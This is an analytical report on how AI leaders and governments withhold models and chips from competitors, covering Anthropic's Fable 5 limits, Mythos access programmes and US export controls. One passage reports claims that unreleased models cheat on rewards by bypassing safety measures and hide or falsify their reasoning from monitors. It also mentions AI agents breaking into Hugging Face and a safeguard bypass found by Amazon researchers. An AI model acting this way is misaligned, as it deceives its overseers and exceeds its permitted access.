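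Windsurf lost reliable access to models that many programmers preferred. It could still buy some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and it could let users connect their own Anthropic accounts and steer them towards Google's Gemini. Windsurf's sale to OpenAI fell through in July, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the company. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access after about six weeks.

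Anthropic cut off Windsurf because OpenAI might soon own it, not because Windsurf had broken its terms. The case is a clear example of a company withholding its model from a competitor for commercial reasons, but the cut-off did little to hold back OpenAI, which had strong models of its own. Anthropic cut off OpenAI directly that August, accusing it of breaking the terms, but said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons between models. A cut-off does most harm to companies that build their products on someone else's model, which gives them a good reason to keep a second supplier.

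Anthropic also has to know who its customers are. It has never officially sold Claude in China, but The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) describes resellers who offer it to Chinese developers on the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram for as little as a tenth of the list price.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes a "striking leap" in test scores. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts their number at about 150.

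A follower excluded from the programme loses more than one restricted by contract terms. It can't use the model for its own research, train on the model's answers or find the model's weaknesses. It can still use the company's older models, and it knows from the published scores that a better model is possible.

Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool, which required keeping the model from everyone else for a while. Anthropic said at the start that it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards, and it did so nine weeks later when it released Fable 5. On this evidence, restricted release delayed followers' access by about two months.

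But restricted release has continued alongside general release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners on the same day as Fable 5 and planned to admit more organisations in consultation with the US government. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the latest Mythos model through verification programmes. Anthropic decides which applicants are legitimate, so it can give some companies a better tool than their competitors have, even if it has no dispute with those competitors.

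### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests to Fable 5, the public version, for signs of misuse. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

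The launch post did not mention another set of limits, on help with building frontier models. Anthropic disclosed them on page 13 of the system card. It gave three examples of the requests it meant:

- building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares data and feeds it to a model in the main stage of training
- building distributed training infrastructure, which divides a training run among many chips
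- designing machine-learning accelerators, the specialised chips themselves

Interconnects preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. In it, Anthropic said it would make Fable less effective on these requests instead of handing them to another model. The limits would "not be visible to the user", who would get a worse answer that looked like Fable's best effort. Anthropic said it could alter the request before the model processed it, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or train a small set of additional weights that changed how the model answered.

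Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up AI development across the field. It was particularly concerned about helping developers whose systems were as dangerous as its own but who might lack "commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. It had raised the same concern in a risk report in February, before the protests.

The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from about 0.1 per cent of organisations. The limits could still have mattered to followers, because very few organisations train frontier models, and a few requests about a training run could matter more to them than thousands about ordinary code.

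### The protests and the reversal

The protests began within hours, and some came from people who usually sided with Anthropic. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, who called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought that concentrating such capabilities would slow science. Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect took the policy to mean that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research.

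Much of the anger was about the secrecy. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable was degrading its work on inference, which means running trained models rather than building them. If so, the limits applied more widely than Anthropic had described. But users couldn't tell, because a deliberately weakened answer looks just like an ordinary bad one. This gave everyone who worked on machine learning a reason to distrust any poor answer, although the limits never affected the great majority of them.

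Hidden limits also undermine independent testing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared academic researchers could not measure the model properly or use it for public-interest AI research. If Fable did badly on a test of AI research, nobody outside Anthropic would know whether the model lacked the ability or the company had suppressed it.

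On 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation for first making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can target fewer requests, which let the company launch quickly with few false alarms.

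This explanation makes technical sense. Someone trying to get round a visible limit can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, the company has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, and Anthropic warned of more false positives. But letting everyone know which model they are using seems worth a few more unnecessary switches to a good older model.

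Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the new fallback among the changes. In the company's own apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, so followers still got Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 on the requests that Anthropic caught. On a general index of AI ability compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 with fallback switched on scored only four points higher than Opus 4.8, the next-best model. The difference may be larger in AI research, but a follower sent back to Opus 4.8 was still using one of the strongest models on the market.

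Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the limits to make it nearly impossible for Chinese developers to use Fable 5 to speed up their own model development. That is probably too strong. Anthropic says the classifiers target a narrow set of topics and should not affect most AI development. Much of the work of building a model is also ordinary programming, so a developer could use Fable 5 for that part and another model for the rest.

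It is also hard to measure how often the AI-building limit applies. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its index. That figure combines fallbacks from all the safeguards, including the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, which were very sensitive at first. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback.

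Later documents leave it unclear whether the AI-building limit is still in force. The June card described the limit in a section on novel safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, of 1 September, has no such section, and its introduction gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes Fable as the version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is more permissive "primarily" in those two fields. Anthropic may have dropped the limit, or it may apply the limit to both versions, in which case it would not appear as a difference between them.

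### Safety or protection of a lead

Anthropic defends the limits by arguing that a tool for speeding up AI research would let a developer with poor safeguards reach dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. It also argues that it had to build the restriction into the product because contract terms wouldn't stop a developer willing to break them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the secrecy a serious mistake but defended the restriction. He thinks a company may legitimately refuse to let customers use its product to build a competing one, whether its motive is safety, commercial advantage or both. He also argues that the realistic alternative to a restricted Fable was Opus 4.8, which customers already had, rather than an unrestricted Mythos.

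This is a good answer to customers who felt that Anthropic had taken something from them, since nobody was worse off than before the launch, but it doesn't address a rival developer's concern about its position relative to Anthropic. If Anthropic's researchers use Mythos 5 to build the next model while the rival's have to use Opus 4.8, the rival falls further behind even though its own tools haven't gotten worse.

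Lambert's best evidence that Anthropic was protecting its lead was that it treated dangers differently. It openly switched users to another model in biology and cybersecurity, but secretly weakened the answers in AI development, where it had competitors. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not built a classifier to downgrade requests about AI research, and argued that a company for which safety was non-negotiable would not have launched with such an unclear filter. Anthropic's later explanation partly supports this argument, because it shows that a quick launch mattered to the company. But within two days Anthropic had done more or less what Lambert asked, so the argument is much weaker against the revised policy.

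Ng's newsletter makes an objection that applies even when users know about the limit. It compares the limit to a hypothetical Microsoft ban on using Windows to build programs that compete with Microsoft's own. The comparison shows how a company with the best general-purpose tool can entrench itself by keeping the tool from competitors, whatever its reasons. It is less convincing as a reply to Anthropic's safety argument, because nobody fears that a badly made rival to Windows would cause a catastrophe. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

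Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic exempted itself. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5 adds to it, probably more than most customers' use of Fable would. The danger from careless rivals is a better reason for the exemption, but only if Anthropic is more careful than they are, which Anthropic judged for itself.

In the system card, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not produced a lasting doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. These judgments make the danger in June look more like a forecast than something Anthropic had already observed. Withholding the model from rivals would bring little safety if it added little to research, but a model can be useful to researchers long before it can replace them, and a company might reasonably want to act early.

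The restriction fits either motive, so Anthropic's treatment of careful competitors would be better evidence of its motive. The June launch post promised vetted access for cyber defenders and biologists but offered no similar route for AI developers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later committed Anthropic to giving biologists a way around limits that still blocked professional drug research. If Anthropic is worried that other developers lack safeguards, developers that can show they have good ones should also be able to apply for access, as should academics who study AI safety, whereas a company mainly interested in protecting its lead would exclude them all.

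Anthropic's behaviour when restraint puts it at a disadvantage would also help distinguish the two readings. A company worried about the pace of AI should sometimes slow its own research and still favour limits on AI-building help after a competitor overtakes it, whereas a company protecting its lead would lose interest in those limits once it lost the lead. Internal records from before the launch would be even better evidence, if a court or regulator ever obtained them.

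Anthropic probably had both motives, judging by what is public. It had written down its safety concern months earlier and disclosed the hidden limits itself, which would be odd if it only wanted to sabotage competitors. But it had also shown with Windsurf that it was willing to withhold Claude to avoid supplying a rival. A follower that can't use the best research tool is equally handicapped either way, so for the argument about early leaders, the motive matters mainly because it affects how long the restriction will last.

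### Models that stay inside the company

A follower can't buy, query or copy a model that its maker keeps for internal use, so it has to build its own. It may not even know that the model exists. Building one was fairly easy in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two graduate students trained a similar model within months, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI released the full version that November. Only a few companies and governments could afford to do the same with a frontier model today.

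Most of what outsiders know about internal models comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review done before internal deployment. At that time, Model 2 was only moderately ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's own test.

By late November the gap between released and unreleased models seemed to have grown. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published on the news site Axios on 24 November, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the new models could be released safely.

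The sources blamed two developments. First, both companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for those that score well. More capable models get better at winning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version.

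These people were anonymous and many of them were worried, so they may have exaggerated. Some of the models' work is public. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written so that a computer could check it step by step, and independent checks confirmed it. In October OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and it withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reported that the 722 manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems.

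These results show that the companies' internal models can do extraordinary mathematics, but they don't measure the gap between internal and public models. Measuring it would require giving both the same problems, compute and amount of human help. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, and OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to try, according to a post by Mowshowitz on the release. The public models were also improving. Anthropic credits Fable 5.2 and its twin Mythos 5.2 with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and with turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

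The delay before public release is even harder to estimate. An internal model could be far ahead of anything on sale and still reach the public three months later, as earlier ones did. The November report raises the possibility that some models will never be released.

### The debate over keeping future models internal

People inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Both proposals come from the same fear, but they would have opposite effects on followers. If a leader stopped training while its rivals continued, the rivals would catch up. If it kept training and used the new models only for its own research, it would have a tool its rivals lacked, and its lead could grow.

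The possible advantage is larger than it was in the summer. Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate from early November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. Suppose, for illustration, that a follower limited to public models gets a speed-up of 1.5. At 1.9, the leader does almost 23 months' worth of ordinary research in a year and the follower does 18. Each year, the follower would fall behind by just over three months of work at its own accelerated pace. If the leader's speed-up were 3, the follower would fall behind by a full year of such work annually.

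An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of the model. In July, AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which shows that a model can do damage outside the company even if it has never been released. Keeping a model internal does prevent customers from misusing it, but the model itself could still misbehave, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

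The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will hold back to its own disadvantage, which would support the safety reading of the Fable limits, but a single delay of unstated length is limited evidence. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Such limits would suit a leader better than stopping alone, because its rivals would have to stop as well.

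Many of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety and release the models anyway. This complicates the premise that a leader will choose to shut others out, because in these accounts the people who most want to withhold the models are worried about safety, while companies face commercial pressure to sell them. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, and a company that sold nothing new would have to fund its next training run some other way.

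In the strategy Big Technology describes, a company with a narrow lead keeps its best model internal and sells products built with it. This might satisfy both the company's safety staff and its investors, but it could also be the most serious outcome for followers. The leader would earn money from the model while keeping its help with AI research to itself. A drug company could buy help designing a molecule, and a mathematician could buy help with a proof, but a rival AI developer could not ask the model to plan a training run.

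## How governments can withhold chips and models

Governments have stronger ways to withhold chips and models than companies do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it applied the same body of law to two AI models. Governments can also hold developers back with safety rules, and critics suspect that these rules protect the leading companies.

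### Why chips are the easiest input to deny

To train a frontier model, a developer needs data, methods, skilled people and compute. Data and methods are easy to copy, and people can change employers or countries. Compute depends on chips, which are physical goods, and very few companies are involved in making the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data.

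American law applies to most of the chip supply chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American tools or software can fall under American export controls even if it never enters the United States. A follower can't get around these controls with one large purchase, because each generation of models tends to need more compute than the last. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes chips and chipmaking equipment as the foundation of the competition between the United States and China, because they determine how much compute each side can deploy.

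### Four years of chip rules

The Commerce Department issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip that calculated just as fast but exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to stay below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A revision in October 2023 extended the controls to the H800 by limiting processing power itself. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, to make it harder for China to produce its own advanced chips.

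The Biden administration's last major rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, and it added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the government loosened its policy on chip sales to buyers in China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau would judge licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. On the bureau's scale of processing power, an H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to fit the 2023 limits. Exporters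 had to certify that the sales would not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to check the chips. Shipments of any chip to China could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

Applications to export chips to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still faced a presumption of refusal. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies headquartered in China needed a licence regardless of destination. But Epoch AI noted in April that American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent cloud compute outside China.

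A US rule in force since 19 November restricts the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million on the Bureau of Industry and Security's scale, or about 760 H200s, little more than a third the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek V3. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on.

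*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just left as head of Nvidia. Huang was back by 4 December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) pointed out that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The US government's next steps are hard to predict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between trading away controls in deals with China and enforcing them firmly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

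### The compute gap

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which combines customs records, company accounts, analysts' figures and satellite images. The figures below are from its *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

| Measure | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | about 10% of the world total | United States 72% |
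| Compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips | just over 5% of the world total | Google alone about 25% |
| New AI compute from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, in 2026 | under 4% of Nvidia's | Nvidia 100% |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest | about 7% of the largest in the world | SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee 100% |

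Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between the first two rows. Epoch estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Google has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world total, so the total is about 20 million and the Chinese companies' legal share is about 1 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate raises China's share of the world total to roughly 8 per cent.

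Renting chips from American cloud providers would raise China's compute further, but nobody knows by how much. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's compute by more than 60 per cent.

A sevenfold gap in compute is serious but not crippling. By Greenblatt's rule, a country with equally productive researchers and a seventh of the leader's compute would do AI research about 40% as fast. It would keep pace only if repeating an advance took less than about 40% of the research the leader needed to make it. These estimates are rough because both countries use much of their compute to serve customers.

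### Evidence that the rules slow China down

Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips, so the gap in compute doesn't prove that the export rules work. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese firms would probably own less compute than their American rivals even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

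Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November. Renting chips abroad was also getting harder, because Nvidia had imposed a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners.

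Smuggling is evidence of both this shortage and weak enforcement. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues give a much higher total, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

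Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that mismatch is innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reach China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

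The first reports after the November rule suggest that stricter enforcement has an effect. Nanos and colleagues relay accounts that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. It is too early to know whether the trade will move elsewhere.

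The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the controls should stay, and that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this would be about three times what Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The paper also claims that Huawei would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, which goes too far. Epoch estimates that Huawei makes about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, so a hundredfold increase would put it ahead unless Nvidia's output also grew enormously.

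### Evidence that the rules spur substitutes

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that the controls help to create the competitor they are meant to hold back. List made the same complaint about Britain's trade restrictions. China responded to the controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But the fund was China's third in a decade, and the first two came before the 2022 rules. China already wanted to make its own chips, and the controls made this more urgent.

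Chinese chips are in wider use than before. Epoch reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute in the year to April 2026, after official exports of Nvidia's H20 paused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and starting to train new ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese companies no longer depend on Nvidia to train large models, though they may still need more chips and time.

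Huawei's harder problem is making enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, giving it about 100 times as much total compute. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its total compute would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing processes by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip with this design is not due until 2030.

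The export rules will probably deprive China of far more compute over the next few years than its new chip industry can replace, but they also encourage that industry to grow. If Chinese chips eventually match Nvidia's, the United States will have lost its easiest way to deny China compute, much as it lost the uranium monopoly once Soviet geologists found enough ore. Repeated changes of policy may combine the disadvantages of strict and loose rules, since each new ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and each relaxation lets them stock up on Nvidia's chips.

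### The order of June 2026

Chip rules don't stop foreigners from using American models. The US government first tried to block such use three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also makes its own models, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

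At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

Anthropic complied but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order was denying foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government could reasonably have worried less about the vulnerabilities Amazon reported than about what the same model might do if someone found a better bypass. A senior official told Fox Business that the company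 had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. That made some sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos, whereas anyone could use Fable.

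Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious bypasses. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, and customers got Fable back the next day. The government dropped its licence requirement but gained a larger role in Anthropic's future releases, without any new law from Congress.

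### Why the order was new in law

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department sends such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, but it had never sent one this broad.

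Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

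Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer never receives the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is also a weak basis for a licence requirement that covers all foreigners.

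An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on the grounds that it exceeded the department's powers. When Lutnick withdrew the order, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. With that wording, he conceded nothing about the law and left the department free to send another letter.

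### Allies, OpenAI and the rules since

The order applied to allies and rivals alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British citizens lost access along with everyone else, much as the McMahon Act had cut Britain off from American nuclear research. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went only to organisations in the United States. Foreign governments and companies learned that an American official could, in a single evening, take away a tool they relied on. Some may now prefer models they can run on their own computers.

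The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. The request weakens the suspicion, which Just Security mentions, that the administration was singling Anthropic out. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order when hundreds of millions of people already had access.

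A staged release of this kind is a mild form of denial, because it gives the first partners a head start of weeks over most customers. The practice may matter more if it becomes routine. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releases, and a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight will find it hard to refuse to take part.

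The government has not turned the June order into a general rule for models. The November chip rule removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights. It also left open whether remote access is an export, because it requires a licence for the chips in a data centre but not for the customer's use of them. American export law in late 2026 therefore has detailed rules for chips but no lasting equivalent for models, only the power that the Commerce Department claimed in June.

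### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Economists call it regulatory capture when rules serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Critics accuse leading AI companies of exaggerating dangers to get licences and standards that newcomers can't afford. Werner argued in 2024 that talk of a race with China wins these companies government support and fits their lobbying for rules that "help cement market positions for established players".

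Three American states have passed laws that can be used to test this charge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

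These laws would do little to shut out newcomers. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California also places some lighter duties, such as incident reports, on smaller developers, but only if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which few small companies could afford. None of the three laws requires a licence to train or sell a model.

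The charge is stronger for mid-sized companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of revenue from a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold, but 0.01 per cent from one with revenue of $50 billion. Even so, $5 million would be small next to the cost of a frontier training run. The penalties are also small. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold.

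Stricter rules could do more to protect incumbents. After the June order, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If a government adopted such a scale as law, the largest companies would have written the standard their competitors had to meet. But the first of the scale's four criteria is how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond tools already available. A bypass of a follower's model that does nothing new would score low on that criterion, while a bypass of the leader's model would score highest.

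The June order is also evidence against the theory of regulatory capture. It was the closest the United States has come to licensing a frontier model, and it took the leading company's best products off the market while competitors kept selling theirs. Anthropic has supported regulation for years, but it is very unlikely to have wanted that. The companies' campaign against open-weight models, including support for a ban on Chinese ones, fits the theory better, because a successful campaign would remove competitors without restricting the companies' own closed models.

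### Limits on training

By autumn 2026 the leading companies were discussing stronger measures than any state had passed. Anthropic had talked of slowing down, and OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits. Both companies were ahead at the time, and a sceptic will notice that a limit on everyone could preserve their position more cheaply than another year of spending.

Limits on training compute can favour leaders or followers, depending on the kind of limit. The usual reply, that limits bind leaders most because leaders reach them first, holds for a fixed cap. If the leader's largest training run uses 10^28 operations and the follower's uses 10^27, a cap at 10^28 stops the leader and lets the follower catch up. Under a rule that no company may more than triple its training compute in a year, the follower can narrow the gap only if the leader grows more slowly than the rule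 allows. A licence to exceed the cap could favour either company, depending on who grants it and whether small companies can realistically apply.

Even a simple cap may not constrain the leader much. If it covers only new training runs, the leader can keep using a more powerful model it has already trained, as the nuclear states kept their bombs under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader can also use that model to find better algorithms, which would let it get more capability from each permitted operation. To constrain the leader effectively, a limit would have to cover internal models and their use in AI research, and outsiders would need a way to check compliance.

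Companies would also struggle to agree on limits by themselves. Competitors who jointly restrict what they produce risk breaking American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval. And an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, which could use the time to catch up. A government that wanted its own companies to slow down without losing their lead would have to slow foreign followers too, and the most practical way to do that is to restrict their supply of chips.

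## How followers obtain what leaders have built

A follower can learn a good deal from the leader even without the best chips or the leader's newest model. It can read published research, hire the leader's staff or see from the leader's results that something is possible. It also benefits because any given level of AI becomes cheaper to reach over time. If the leader sells access to its model, the follower can train its own model on the answers. The follower may also be able to steal the leader's model if the leader's security is poor.

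### Published research

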